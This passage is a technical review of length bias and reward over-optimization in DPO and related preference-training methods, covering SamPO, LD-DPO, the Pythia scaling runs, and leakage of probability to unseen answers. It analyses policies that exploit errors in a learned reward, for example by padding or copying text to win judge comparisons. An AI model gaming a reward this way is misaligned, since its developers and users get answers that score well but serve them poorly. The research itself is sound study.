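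Their experiment is more informative. They selected two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback by length alone, one where the preferred answer was always longer and one where it was always shorter. They trained Tulu 2 13B, an open model already fine-tuned to follow instructions, on each subset and on the full set of 61,000 pairs. They repeated all three runs with SamPO, their modified version of DPO. The averages below cover five benchmarks, including IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as a minimum word count.

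| Training pairs | DPO, average | DPO, IFEval | SamPO, average | SamPO, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer longer | 50.99 | 37.89 | 50.75 | 38.01 |
| Preferred answer shorter | 40.59 | 6.00 | 49.73 | 33.93 |
| Full set | 51.97 | 43.76 | 52.81 | 44.12 |

The starting model averaged 49.69, with 37.17 on IFEval, so DPO on the pairs with shorter preferred answers did serious damage. IFEval accounts for about two thirds of the drop. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 55.53 to 54.87, so the model seems to have kept its knowledge but lost much of its ability to write a usable answer.

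Lu and colleagues also tracked the implicit reward on a common test set. With plain DPO, the reward in the run on longer preferred answers followed a similar path to the reward in the full run, but it collapsed in the run on shorter preferred answers. They conclude that DPO underestimates the reward of short preferred answers so badly that training breaks down.

The token sum suggests a different mechanism. If the policy drifts away from all the answers in the data, with an average log ratio of −0.05 per token, a preferred answer of 100 tokens has a log ratio of −5 and a rejected answer of 200 tokens has one of −10. The preferred answer leads by 5 although the policy has learned nothing about quality. When the preferred answer is always shorter, this drift lowers the loss, though it could well ruin the model's writing. On a test pair with the lengths reversed, the same drift leaves the preferred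 answer 5 behind. UltraFeedback's preferred answers are longer more often than not, so the test reward should fall. This matches what Lu and colleagues saw, but nobody has tested this mechanism.

A simpler possibility is that the policy learned "longer is better" from one subset and "shorter is better" from the other, since length alone identifies the preferred answer in both. Very short answers fail benchmarks that long-winded ones pass. Answer lengths would have helped to distinguish between the explanations, but the benchmark table doesn't include them for these runs.

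SamPO compares the same number of tokens from each answer. For each pair, it randomly draws T_m = min(T_w, T_l) tokens from each answer, which keeps all of the shorter one, and sums only their log ratios. In the example with uniform drift, SamPO would compare the shorter answer's 100 tokens with a random 100 of the longer answer's 200. Both sums would be about −5, and the false lead would disappear. This may be why SamPO prevented the collapse. On the shorter-preferred pairs, it did little beyond preventing the collapse, since its average of 49.73 is almost exactly the starting model's.

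Lu and colleagues also tried averaging the log ratios over each answer and multiplying by the mean length of the two answers. They preferred random sampling because averaging smooths away differences between tokens. On the full dataset, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 17.6% with sampling, 14.5% with averaging, and 15.0% with plain DPO. Sampling adds little noise. Three random seeds of an iterative version, trained on Llama 3 8B Instruct, gave benchmark averages within 0.3 points of one another.

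If unequal token counts caused most of the growth in length, SamPO should remove most of it. The results are mixed:

| Model and test prompts | Tokens after DPO | Tokens after SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 13B, AlpacaEval 2 | 372 | 339 |
| Pythia 2.8B, HH | 250 | 113 |
| Pythia 2.8B, TL;DR | 54 | 70 |

Tulu started at 262 tokens, so SamPO undid only 30% of the growth. The large reduction on HH is measured against a DPO model whose answers averaged 250 tokens. Generation was capped at 256 tokens, so most of those answers ran until they hit the cap. On TL;DR, SamPO made the summaries longer.

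In some one-epoch runs on Llama 3 8B Instruct, which wrote 421 tokens on average before training, SamPO left the average almost unchanged at β = 0.5 (424 tokens) and reduced it to 317 at β = 0.01. Allowing more departure from the reference model thus shortened the answers, whereas it had lengthened them with plain DPO on Pythia. Plain DPO hadn't lengthened the Llama model's answers either, so the change of model may matter as much as the change of loss.

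None of these measurements shows what happened to the length correlation on the policy's own answers. SamPO changes the sum used in training, but the implicit reward of a finished answer is still a sum over all its tokens. So a policy that drifts evenly under SamPO training would still show the correlation from the worked example.

### The gradient argument behind LD-DPO

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, offer a different derivation of why DPO should favour long answers. They treat the loss as a function of two numbers, the policy's probabilities for the preferred and rejected answers, and compare the derivatives:

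|∂L/∂π(y_w|x)| ÷ |∂L/∂π(y_l|x)| = π(y_l|x) ÷ π(y_w|x).

The less probable answer has the larger derivative, and this is usually the longer answer because every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one. By this reasoning, DPO makes the model more verbose because it mainly raises the preferred answer's probability when that answer is the longer one. When the rejected answer is longer, DPO mainly lowers that answer's probability, which doesn't necessarily make the short preferred answer more likely.

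The formula is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because training adjusts the model's weights, not the answers' probabilities directly. If every token has probability 0.5, a 40-token answer is about a million times less probable than a 20-token one, and the derivatives with respect to these probabilities differ by the same factor. But a change in the weights alters an answer's probability in proportion to that probability, which exactly cancels the difference. The derivatives with respect to the two log-probabilities have the same size, βσ(−Δ), whatever the lengths. The longer answer's only remaining advantage is that, as already noted, it adds more token-level terms to the gradient.

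The plots offered in support compare the policy's log-probabilities for the two answers without subtracting the reference model's. Any language model gives long texts low probabilities, both before and after DPO, so these plots don't show that the implicit reward depends on length.

The method itself, LD-DPO, doesn't depend on the derivation. It divides the longer answer in each pair into a part as long as the shorter answer and an excess part, and gives the excess tokens a reduced weight α between 0 and 1:

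log π̂(y|x) = (log-probabilities of the shared-length tokens) + α × (log-probabilities of the excess tokens).

Setting α to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 ignores the longer answer's excess tokens. If the answers have 100 and 200 tokens and α is 0.5, the longer one counts as if it had 150. SamPO discards tokens from anywhere in the longer answer, whereas LD-DPO always keeps the opening at full weight. If the preference signal lies mostly near the start, as Qi and colleagues suggest, LD-DPO should lose less of it.

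Liu and colleagues trained six models on UltraFeedback, and LD-DPO gave shorter answers than plain DPO in every case. Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote 326 tokens on AlpacaEval 2 before training, 393 after DPO and 308 after LD-DPO. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 38.3% to 40.2% with DPO and 44.0% with LD-DPO. Most of the shortening came from lowering α from 1 to 0.5. Lowering it further barely changed length and made the scores worse, so the excess tokens evidently contain some information about quality.

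They also propose 1 − α, taken at the best-performing α, as a measure of how sensitive a model is to length. The value is 0.7 for Llama 2 13B Chat, 0.5 for Llama 3 8B Instruct and 0.4 for Qwen2 7B Instruct. They take this as a sign that more capable models are less sensitive to length, but three models are weak evidence for that claim. Because α is chosen for benchmark scores, the measure could also vary with anything that affects those scores.

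One of their ablations fits poorly with their claim that long preferred answers are the main cause of verbosity. They reason that lowering a rejected answer's probability may not affect length. On AlpacaEval 2, reducing the weight of excess tokens only in preferred answers made Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers 41 tokens shorter than plain DPO's, and doing so only in rejected answers made them 42 tokens shorter. On MT-Bench, a smaller set of test conversations, the reduction was 21 tokens for preferred answers and 40 for rejected ones.

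Lowering the probability of long rejected answers therefore seems to have made this policy's answers longer, perhaps because of how answers end. The excess part of a long rejected answer normally includes the marker that ends the text, and DPO lowers the probability of that marker along with the rest. If this effect generalizes, the policy becomes less likely to stop at any given point. As the example with stopping probabilities showed, a small drop in that likelihood can double the length of its answers.

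## Three model sizes and seven values of β

If the length correlation comes from adding up log ratios over tokens, it should get stronger as the policy moves further from the reference model. Testing this takes many runs that end at different distances from the reference, which Rafailov and colleagues produced for their study of over-optimization. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the 92,000 TL;DR pairs, using three losses and seven values of β, which would make 63 runs if they tried every combination. They cover length in one paragraph and one plot, and the correlation seems to be strongest in the policies that moved least, the opposite of what we would expect if it came from adding up log ratios.

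All three losses depend on the margin Δ between a pair's implicit rewards. They differ most in how they treat a pair once its margin passes 1.

| Loss | Formula | Effect on a pair with a margin above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(Δ) | Keeps raising the margin, with less and less force |
| SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) | max(0, 1 − Δ) | None |
| IPO (identity preference optimization) | (Δ − 1)² | Pulls the margin back towards 1 |

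Rafailov and colleagues ran each configuration once, for one pass through the pairs, and evaluated the final model and four intermediate checkpoints. For each evaluation, they sampled summaries of 256 held-out posts and used GPT-4 Turbo to compare each with the summary in the dataset. With 256 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so a small dip in one run could easily be noise. The evidence for over-optimization is that the win-rate curve has the same shape across runs.

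### Win rates rise, then fall

For all three losses, the summaries' win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence from the reference model increased. In runs with a small β, win rates typically peaked after about a quarter of the epoch and then declined while the divergence kept growing. Those policies had not yet seen any pair twice, so repeated passes over the data can't be the cause.

The peak might come earlier than a quarter of the way through the epoch, but there were too few checkpoints to tell. It also comes surprisingly soon after the learning rate reaches its full value. The rate climbs over the first 150 of about 720 updates, so a run that peaked at a quarter of an epoch had made only about 30 updates at the full rate.

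DPO and SLiC behaved similarly. IPO reached lower divergences at the same β and over-optimized less, as its designers had argued it should. They said DPO's loss fails to enforce the KL constraint because it always rewards a larger margin. But SLiC's loss stops rewarding a larger margin at 1, and SLiC still behaved like DPO. Perhaps IPO differs because its loss also pulls margins above 1 back down. All pairs share the same weights, so an update for one pair can raise another pair's margin well past 1, and only IPO corrects this.

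At the same β, the 1B model moved much further from its reference model than the larger models did, began to over-optimize almost immediately, and wrote worse summaries. The 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no over-optimization.

A developer could not easily see any of this in the training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between a checkpoint's win rate and how often its implicit reward ranked preference pairs correctly. For IPO they found a weak positive relation, but it disappeared within each model size. The loss did not predict win rate any better. An implicit reward can therefore rank pairs well while the policy that defines it writes poor summaries.

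### The fitted curve and the KL budget

To describe the hump, Rafailov and colleagues borrowed a formula from RLHF:

R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The β in this formula is a fitted constant, unrelated to DPO's β. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found the formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score, R. Rafailov and colleagues replaced R with GPT-4 win rates.

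The curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). If α/β is 2.5, for example, the best KL divergence is about 20 nats, and at about 148 nats the policy has lost everything it gained. The second divergence is 7.4 times the first for any values of α and β.

The formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, d(α − βd), did about as well. Gao and colleagues found that second form for best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and a reward model picks one. The win rates therefore don't show that DPO follows the reinforcement learning curve rather than the best-of-n curve. The formula also gives R = 0 at d = 0, where a fine-tuned model already wins some comparisons, and Gao and colleagues warn that it probably fails near the origin.

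Results on model size appear to conflict. Gao and colleagues found that RLHF policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, whereas the smallest Pythia model went wrong much sooner than the others. But the RLHF experiment kept the reward model the same size while the policy grew. DPO can't vary the two sizes separately, because the policy defines the reward. A 1B policy trained with DPO also has a 1B reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models gave better true scores.

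How much divergence should a developer allow, then? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit that depends on the amount of preference data. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain in average true reward is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are candidates for a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget can't raise the limit, and the policy may exploit errors in the learned reward.

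For 92,000 comparisons and p = 1, the most generous value, the logarithm is about 12 nats. It is already 10.7 after a quarter of the epoch, when the policy has seen 23,000 comparisons, so the remaining three quarters of the data add only 1.4 nats of useful budget. In the runs with a small β, the divergence kept rising anyway, which may partly explain why they peaked so early.

These numbers are not a recommended setting. The derivation treats the true rewards of different answers as independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third, but a language model can generalize from the comparisons it is trained on. Aouad and colleagues tested their formula on separate reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, not on DPO.

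### Length correlation by size and KL budget

For the length analysis, Rafailov and colleagues regressed the log ratio of each policy's own answers on length, without an intercept:

log[π(yᵢ|xᵢ)/π_ref(yᵢ|xᵢ)] = γ̂|yᵢ| + εᵢ,

where |yᵢ| is the length of answer i, γ̂ is the slope and εᵢ is whatever the line leaves unexplained. They fitted a separate line for each model size and checkpoint and plotted the values of R².

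They report that R² was higher for weaker models, especially the 1B model. They call this a clear scaling law, which is a strong term for a comparison of three sizes where the main difference is between the 1B model and the other two. They also report, of the KL budget, that "under a smaller budget all model sizes exhibit higher extrapolation behavior." Taken literally, this means length explained more of the implicit reward in policies that had less room to depart from the reference model.

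The second pattern is somewhat uncertain because the paper's terminology is inconsistent. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the early peak in win rates to "wider KL budgets" in the main text, "a lower KL constraint" in one caption and "a low KL budget" in another. All three phrases must refer to a small β, which permits more divergence. If "smaller budget" in the length result also meant a small β, the finding would be reversed.

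The literal reading is more likely. The length plot's caption calls models with a small KL budget "smaller capacity models", and the explanation after it refers to "limited KL budgets". Neither phrase would fit the policies with the most freedom to drift from the reference model. Still, the text gives no R² values, and at least one caption uses the term backwards, so the direction is worth checking against the plotted points.

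The uncertainty about whether R² rises or falls with KL divergence also affects the result on model size, because the 1B model had the largest divergence at a given β. If R² falls as divergence grows, the 1B model's extra divergence should have lowered its R², and the real effect of size is larger than it looks. If R² rises, the extra divergence alone could explain the difference between the models.

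### Forcing the line through the origin

Fitting the line without an intercept could produce either trend. On a policy's own answers, the average log ratio is the KL divergence from the reference model, so a policy that has moved further from that model has higher log ratios on average. A uniform increase in log ratios would change only the intercept of an ordinary regression, but it changes the slope of a line forced through the origin.

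Suppose two policies write answers that average 50 tokens, with a standard deviation of 20. In both, the log ratio rises by 0.1 per token and has a variance of 10. The only difference is that every log ratio is 5 higher in the second policy, which gives it a KL divergence of 10 nats instead of 5.

| How R² is computed | KL of 5 nats | KL of 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Line with an intercept | 40% | 40% |
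| Line through the origin, compared with the mean | 40% | 6% |
| Line through the origin, compared with zero | 83% | 91% |

The relation between length and reward is identical in the two policies, so the ordinary R² correctly stays the same. The R² of a line through the origin falls sharply as divergence grows if it is computed relative to the mean, much as Rafailov and colleagues describe, but rises if it is computed relative to zero. Their finding could therefore be an artefact if they plotted the version relative to the mean. If they plotted the version relative to zero, the missing intercept probably worked against the finding, which would make it more convincing.

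A roughly uniform increase could occur if the policy changes mostly in the first few tokens of an answer, as Qi and colleagues found for a Llama model. Short and long answers would then gain about equally, since both have these tokens. In practice the extra divergence would also add scatter. If it doubled the variance in the second policy from 10 to 20, the ordinary R² would fall from 40% to 20%. So a genuine decline is also possible if the additional drift is mostly unrelated to length.

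### Does limited capacity explain the pattern?

Rafailov and colleagues hypothesize that both patterns arise because a model with few parameters or a small KL budget has limited capacity, and so extrapolates more strongly from simple features such as length. This extrapolation could then cause problems on answers unlike those in the data. They cite earlier work which found that algorithms like DPO learn features in an order that depends on how simple and common the features are.

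The idea is plausible for model size, because a small model may struggle to tell an accurate summary from an inaccurate one but can easily learn to write more. However, length doesn't help much in classifying the TL;DR pairs. Given the average lengths and spread in that dataset, always picking the longer summary would be right only about 55% of the time, if lengths are roughly normal and unrelated within a pair. One could test whether the 1B model learned this rule from the pairs by measuring the length correlation on the dataset answers at all three sizes. If it did, its implicit reward should follow length more closely there too than the larger models' rewards do.

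The argument is weaker for the KL budget. In the exact solution to the DPO objective, β log[π/π_ref] equals the true reward plus a constant for each prompt, whatever the value of β. Raising β shrinks all the log ratios by the same factor, so the parts that reflect length and quality shrink together, and R² stays the same on a fixed set of answers to one prompt. The policy's own answers do change with β, but this needn't change the correlation between reward and length. If the two are jointly normal under the reference model, moving probability towards high-reward answers shifts both averages and leaves their correlation unchanged. So a tight KL budget does not in itself make a policy favour simple features. Any such effect would have to come from the ways actual training falls short of the exact solution.

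One possible explanation is the order in which the policy learns features. Park and colleagues saw answer length nearly double within the first tenth of an epoch on HH. If length changes first and subtler features follow, R² will start high and decline as those features begin to affect the reward. Early checkpoints also have the lowest KL divergence, so R² would be high at low divergence even in runs with a small β.

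A large β may have much the same effect as stopping early. RMSProp, the optimizer in these runs, rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels β's influence on the first steps. Runs with different values of β should therefore start out similarly. They separate once the margins grow, and a run with a large β slows down sooner because it needs smaller log ratios to reach the same margin. Gao and colleagues similarly found that a KL penalty in RLHF affected the true score in the same way as early stopping. Tracking R² through a single run would help test whether β limits R² directly. β is constant within a run, so if R² falls during training, a tight budget set by β can't be the cause.

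The finding still fits poorly with the token-sum account, in which R² rises with drift. It doesn't rule that account out, because a change in how readily the policy stops can create a strong correlation with very little divergence. In the earlier example, where the policy halves its chance of stopping at each token, length explains all of the variance in the implicit reward at only 0.31 nats. If the policy's choice of words also drifts evenly, the added scatter lowers R² to about 67% at 1.3 nats. Beyond that point, the sum over tokens contributes most of the correlation, and R² rises again, to 77% at 5 nats. Both mechanisms could therefore be at work, with R² first falling and then rising. But R² stops falling early in this example, so the combination would explain the Pythia result only if the divergences were small or the drift was uneven.

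### Evidence from other models

Rafailov and colleagues repeated part of the study on the HH dialogues with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. DPO and SLiC both over-optimized again as KL divergence grew. They didn't repeat the length regression, and they lacked the computing resources to train a model larger than 6.9B. Other researchers have since worked on remedies for over-optimization, including Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), who propose a method based on reweighting examples in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*.

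Nobody appears to have repeated the length regression on a larger model. The closest evidence on model size comes from the *BA-DPO* experiments, where plain DPO's bias gap was larger in the smaller model. This agrees with the Pythia result but is indirect evidence, because the gap was measured on held-out preference pairs rather than on answers the policy wrote.

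## How probability reaches answers outside the data

DPO's loss includes only the answers in the training pairs, but training also changes the probabilities of other answers. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so any probability the training answers lose overall goes to unseen answers. In their study of over-optimization, Rafailov and colleagues argue that preference data barely restrict where that probability goes.

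### One prompt, three answers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. One annotator preferred answer 1 to answer 2, another preferred answer 2 to answer 1, and nobody judged answer 3. If Δ is the implicit reward of answer 1 minus that of answer 2, the loss is

−log σ(Δ) − log σ(−Δ).

The loss reaches its minimum, 2 log 2, when Δ is zero. If the reference model gives answers 1 and 2 equal probability, Δ is zero for every policy that also gives them equal probability. The policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) therefore both have the lowest possible loss. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) used the second policy when it first made this argument, for a related loss. Rafailov and colleagues use the extreme case, (0, 0, 1). Δ is undefined there because both log ratios are minus infinity, but a policy can get as close to (0, 0, 1) as one likes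 without raising the loss.

Probability can move to answers outside the data even when annotators agree. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an example with a single pair, in which answer 1 beats answer 2, and a third answer that isn't in the data. If the policy gives answers 1 and 2 probabilities a and b, and the reference model gives each 0.5, the loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). For any fixed a > 0, the loss goes to zero as b does, so a policy with probabilities (0.1, 0, 0.9) has the same loss as one with (1, 0, 0).

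The same paper concludes that DPO has solutions that RLHF cannot produce. This conclusion depends on the reference model giving answer 3 a probability of exactly zero, which RLHF's closed-form solution cannot raise. But an ordinary language model gives every token a nonzero probability. If the reference model gives answer 3 a probability of 1% and splits the rest equally, RLHF also produces (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) when its reward model scores answer 3 about 6β higher than the others. At β = 0.1, that is an error of only 0.6, and nothing in the training pairs would correct it.

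In practice, RLHF computes its KL penalty on answers the policy has just written, so the penalty grows as the policy writes answer 3 more often. Offline DPO computes no penalty on the policy's new answers. According to *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), the KL divergence of the policy's own output can then be unbounded if the reference model covers the possible answers poorly. The same paper notes that the usual claim that DPO is equivalent to RLHF requires the implicit reward to be right for every answer, which fitting to a sample of answers cannot guarantee.

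### Rank deficiency and Proposition 1

Real datasets leave far more freedom than the three-answer example. The log ratios of all possible answers to all prompts form one long vector. Each training pair corresponds to a matrix row with +1 for the preferred answer, −1 for the rejected answer and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying this row by the vector gives the difference between the two answers' log ratios. The matrix for the TL;DR data has 92,000 rows but far more columns, one for every possible answer to every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single prompt has 2.5 billion possible two-token answers.

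A matrix with so many more columns than rows has a large null space, which here means a large set of changes to the log ratios that leave every margin as it was. Rafailov and colleagues call this rank deficiency. Their Proposition 1 has two conditions:

1. Some non-zero change that affects only answers in the data leaves every margin unchanged.
2. Every prompt has at least one possible answer that is not in the data.

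The loss then has infinitely many minima that put probability on unseen answers. The proof constructs them by lowering the probabilities of training answers without changing any margin, and moving the freed probability to an unseen answer. In the three-answer example, dividing the first two probabilities in (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) by 9 and moving the freed probability to the third gives (0.05, 0.05, 0.90), which has the same loss.

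The first condition always holds, because dividing the probabilities of all the training answers to a prompt by the same number never changes a margin. Rafailov and colleagues describe it as the harder condition to meet and say that conflicting preferences can satisfy it. Conflict matters because without it, if each answer's probability can vary freely, DPO's loss keeps falling as the margins grow and never reaches a minimum, so the proposition has no minima to apply to. IPO's and SLiC's losses do reach a minimum, so the proposition doesn't require conflict for them. Even without conflict, the practical conclusion still holds for DPO, because many very different policies can have the same loss.

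If the two answers in every pair had the same number of tokens, the loss could not distinguish a policy that favours long answers from one that favours short ones. Adding any constant c per token to every answer's log ratio, then rescaling the probabilities to add to one, would shift both log ratios in a pair by the same amount and leave the margin between them unchanged.

Real pairs do restrict c. The average length gap in TL;DR is small, but individual pairs differ by much more, in both directions, so a strong length term would rank many pairs wrongly and raise the loss. This fits the weak correlation Park and colleagues found on dataset answers. But the pairs restrict c only for answers in the data. In this picture every answer has its own entry, so an unseen answer's log ratio can depend on length in any way.

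The proposition shows that bad policies can tie with good ones. It doesn't determine which of them training will produce, because an update to a neural network that changes one answer's probability also changes the probabilities of similar answers.

### A decision tree with one preference

Rafailov and colleagues examined what training does in practice using a decision tree small enough that they could compute the probability of every path. Each path consists of three choices with three options each, so there are 27 paths. The policy was a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time. They first trained it to imitate three demonstrated paths, then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC to a single preference between two of the three. They used β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

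With all three losses, a substantial share of the probability moved to a few paths outside the preference data. The probability of the two paths in the data, including the preferred one, could fall substantially. The trends were similar for all three values of β, but the results were noisy. In one DPO run at β = 0.1, the preferred path seemed to keep much of its probability, but Rafailov and colleagues warn against relying on this result. They repeated the run three times to show how much the outcome varies, and they interpret the noise as a sign that the loss has many solutions.

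The loss does little to keep the preferred path's probability from changing. With β at 0.01, IPO's target margin of 1 requires the two log ratios to differ by 100. If imitation gave each demonstrated path a probability of about one third, the preferred path's log ratio can rise by at most log 3, or about 1.1. The rejected path's log ratio has to fall by about 99 to make up the rest, and once it has fallen far enough, the preferred path's probability has little effect on the loss.

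Rafailov and colleagues deliberately chose an extreme case, a single preference. *Is DPO Superior to PPO* reports a milder case with eight prompts, eight possible answers and several preferences for each prompt. DPO raised the probability of one unseen answer from 0.11 to 0.23. A separately trained reward model also overrated some unseen answers, but RLHF's KL penalty limited the effect on the policy.

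The tree shows leakage to unseen paths, but it can't show a length correlation because every path has three choices. Testing whether long paths receive more of the leaked probability would require a tree in which some paths end early.

### How leakage could favour long answers

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) analyses an even simpler model, a bag-of-words policy, which gives every word a score and ignores word order. For a single pair of equally long answers, the paper proves that DPO moves probability away from the preferred answer and towards unseen sequences made up only of the words that most distinguish that answer from the rejected one.

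Suppose the vocabulary is "good", "bad" and "dog", every answer has two words, and all nine possible answers start at 11%. The preferred answer is "good dog" and the rejected one is "bad dog". The word "dog" occurs in both and cancels, so training only raises the score of "good" and lowers the score of "bad". This steadily widens the margin between the two answers, but the probability of the preferred answer rises and then falls. It is 16% when the scores reach +1 and −1, and 10% at +2 and −2. By then "good good", which is not in the training data, has 75%.

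Stopping training earlier would have avoided this, but *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* notes that the right time to stop differs from pair to pair, so stopping early enough for pairs with similar answers means underfitting pairs whose answers differ more.

This extension of the example is not from that paper, but it illustrates the effect on length. The model now writes one token at a time, and the end marker is a fourth token. At first, all four tokens are equally likely at each step, so answers average three words. The model is then trained on the same pair. Both answers contain one end marker, so its score stays at zero, but raising the score of "good" lowers the end marker's probability. When the scores of "good" and "bad" reach +2 and −2, the chance of stopping at each step has dropped from 25% to 10.5%, and answers average 8.5 words.

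Length explains about 91% of the variance in the implicit reward across the model's own answers, but none in the training pair, where both answers have two words. So the whole pattern found in Pythia can arise from a pair with no length gap, only through a favoured word taking probability from the end marker. In real language models, the probability of stopping depends on context, and tokens don't all start out equally likely, so the effect could be much smaller or even reversed. Tracking the end marker's probability during DPO training, on fixed texts of equal length, would test this with fairly little compute.

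### The bootstrapping account

Rafailov and colleagues propose a different mechanism, taken from reinforcement learning. Methods in that field commonly estimate how good an action is by adding its immediate reward to an estimate of the rewards that will follow. This is called bootstrapping, because one estimate rests on another. When a method learns from fixed data, some of those later estimates are for actions the data never covered, and an overestimate for one of these actions can spread back to the estimates for earlier actions.

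In a language model the actions are tokens. Let s be the text so far, a the next token and s′ the text with a added. The soft Bellman equation, which describes the optimal policy under a KL penalty, is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + V(s′) if a continues the answer,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a|s) if a is the end marker.

Here r is the reward for a single token, and V is the soft value, which sums up the prospects of an unfinished text:

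V(s) = β log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/β).

The policy gives token a the probability exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β). Q(s, a) includes the estimated value of everything that might follow token a, which is zero when a is the end marker.

Suppose three tokens could come next, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Each has a true value of 0, counting both its own reward and what follows. The model's estimates are correct for the first two, but its estimate for the third, which never occurred in the data at this point, is 1. The soft value should be 0 but is instead β log(0.9 + 0.1 · e^(1/β)).

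| β | Soft value | Policy's probability of the third token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 99.96% |

At a large β, averaging removes most of the overestimate. As β shrinks, the soft value approaches the highest single estimate. Rafailov and colleagues describe this as a more optimistic estimate and more bootstrapping from unseen tokens. Underestimates do much less harm. If the model's estimate for the third token had been −1, the soft value would have been −0.07 at β = 1 and −0.01 at β = 0.1. So even if overestimates and underestimates were equally common, the soft value would be too high.

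Rafailov and colleagues use this to explain over-optimization and don't apply it to length, but doing so is straightforward. One step before the situation above, suppose the reference model is equally likely to stop or to continue into it. Stopping is worth 0 and continuing is worth the inflated soft value. The policy then continues with a probability of 54% at β = 1 and 99.95% at β = 0.1, so at the lower β one bad estimate about a later token almost rules out stopping.

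The comparison between values of β assumes that the error in reward stays at 1. But in DPO, a token's implicit reward is β times a log ratio. If training produced the same mistaken log ratio at every β, the error in reward would shrink in proportion to β, and the policy's probabilities would be the same for every β. A small β makes the policy worse only if it also lets the log ratios of unseen tokens grow. That is plausible, since a small β requires larger log ratios on the training pairs, but the Bellman equation doesn't imply it.

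### Does the equation cause anything?

The more basic objection is that DPO never bootstraps. Q-learning, the family of methods this idea comes from, bootstraps by computing a target from the current estimate of V(s′) and adjusting Q(s, a) towards it. Repeating this step carries an error backwards from later tokens to earlier ones. In DPO, summing an answer's token rewards with the Bellman equation cancels the soft values of all the intermediate texts. Only the prompt's soft value is left, and that cancels too because both answers in a pair share the prompt. The loss therefore contains no soft values for a gradient step to pass back.

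The equation also holds for any language model, just as every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove the token-level version in *From r to Q*, where they also write that "DPO does not train a policy to maximize reward".

A worse problem for the account is that the soft values depend on the choice of reward. Suppose each token's reward is its own implicit reward, β log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)]. The soft value of every unfinished text is then β log Σₐ π(a|s) = β log 1 = 0. Hejna and colleagues make the same observation for their related method. No values are inflated under this choice, yet the policy is exactly the same, so an overestimate that appears only under other choices of reward can't have caused the policy's behaviour.

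Part of the account holds without estimates of future reward. Training can change the probabilities of tokens that never occur in the data, because the probabilities of all tokens at a given position must add up to one. When DPO makes a rejected token less likely, the alternatives at that position become more likely as a group, whether or not they ever occurred there. When the rejected token is the end marker, this pushes the model towards longer answers, an effect for which the LD-DPO ablation gave tentative evidence. Training on the preferred answer's end marker pushes the other way, and which effect is stronger probably depends on how similar the two endings are.

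To test whether bootstrapping adds to length bias, one could train the same model on the same pairs with DPO and with a method that does fit bootstrapped targets. If the bootstrapped model's answers grew much longer than the DPO model's, bootstrapping would be a source of length bias, but in a method other than DPO.

### Searching for the most probable answer

Rafailov and colleagues interpret one of their experiments as support for treating the policy as a reward to search over. The experiment uses beam search instead of sampling a single answer. Beam search extends several partial answers, or beams, at once and keeps only the most probable ones. With more beams, it usually gets closer to the single most probable answer. By their derivation, searching a DPO policy for probable answers is equivalent to searching for answers with a high learned reward, after accounting for the KL penalty.

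Rafailov and colleagues ran beam search on Pythia 2.8B policies trained on TL;DR with three values of β, using 256 held-out posts and GPT-4 as judge. Five beams raised the win rate by 10 to 15% over a single beam. With more than five, answers became extremely long and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. They interpret this as over-optimization of the learned reward.

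The growth in length seems surprising because long answers generally have lower probabilities, so a search for the most probable answer should favour short ones. One of the published samples suggests how the search could still favour long ones. With 20 beams, the policy summarized a post about a workplace injury, then wrote "A:" and began copying the post, breaking off mid-sentence.

Copying lowers the log-probability very little because each next token is nearly certain. If the policy copies 200 tokens with a probability of 99% each, the log-probability falls by only 2.0. Ending the answer where the end marker has a probability of 1% lowers it by 4.6. If the search stops at a length limit, the copy's log-probability includes no end marker, so the copy scores higher than the finished summary. Beam-search programs that divide the log-probability by the number of tokens would favour the copy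 even more.

The other two published samples with 20 beams are normal summaries of a few sentences, so a minority of runaway answers may have raised the average length while most answers stayed short.

The effect isn't specific to DPO. Rafailov and colleagues repeated the search with a 6-billion-parameter model that another group had trained on TL;DR with PPO. Two beams improved the win rate and shortened the answers, but five and seven beams lengthened them and lowered the win rate. The copying might come from the underlying language model, so a similar search on a model with no preference training would be a useful control.

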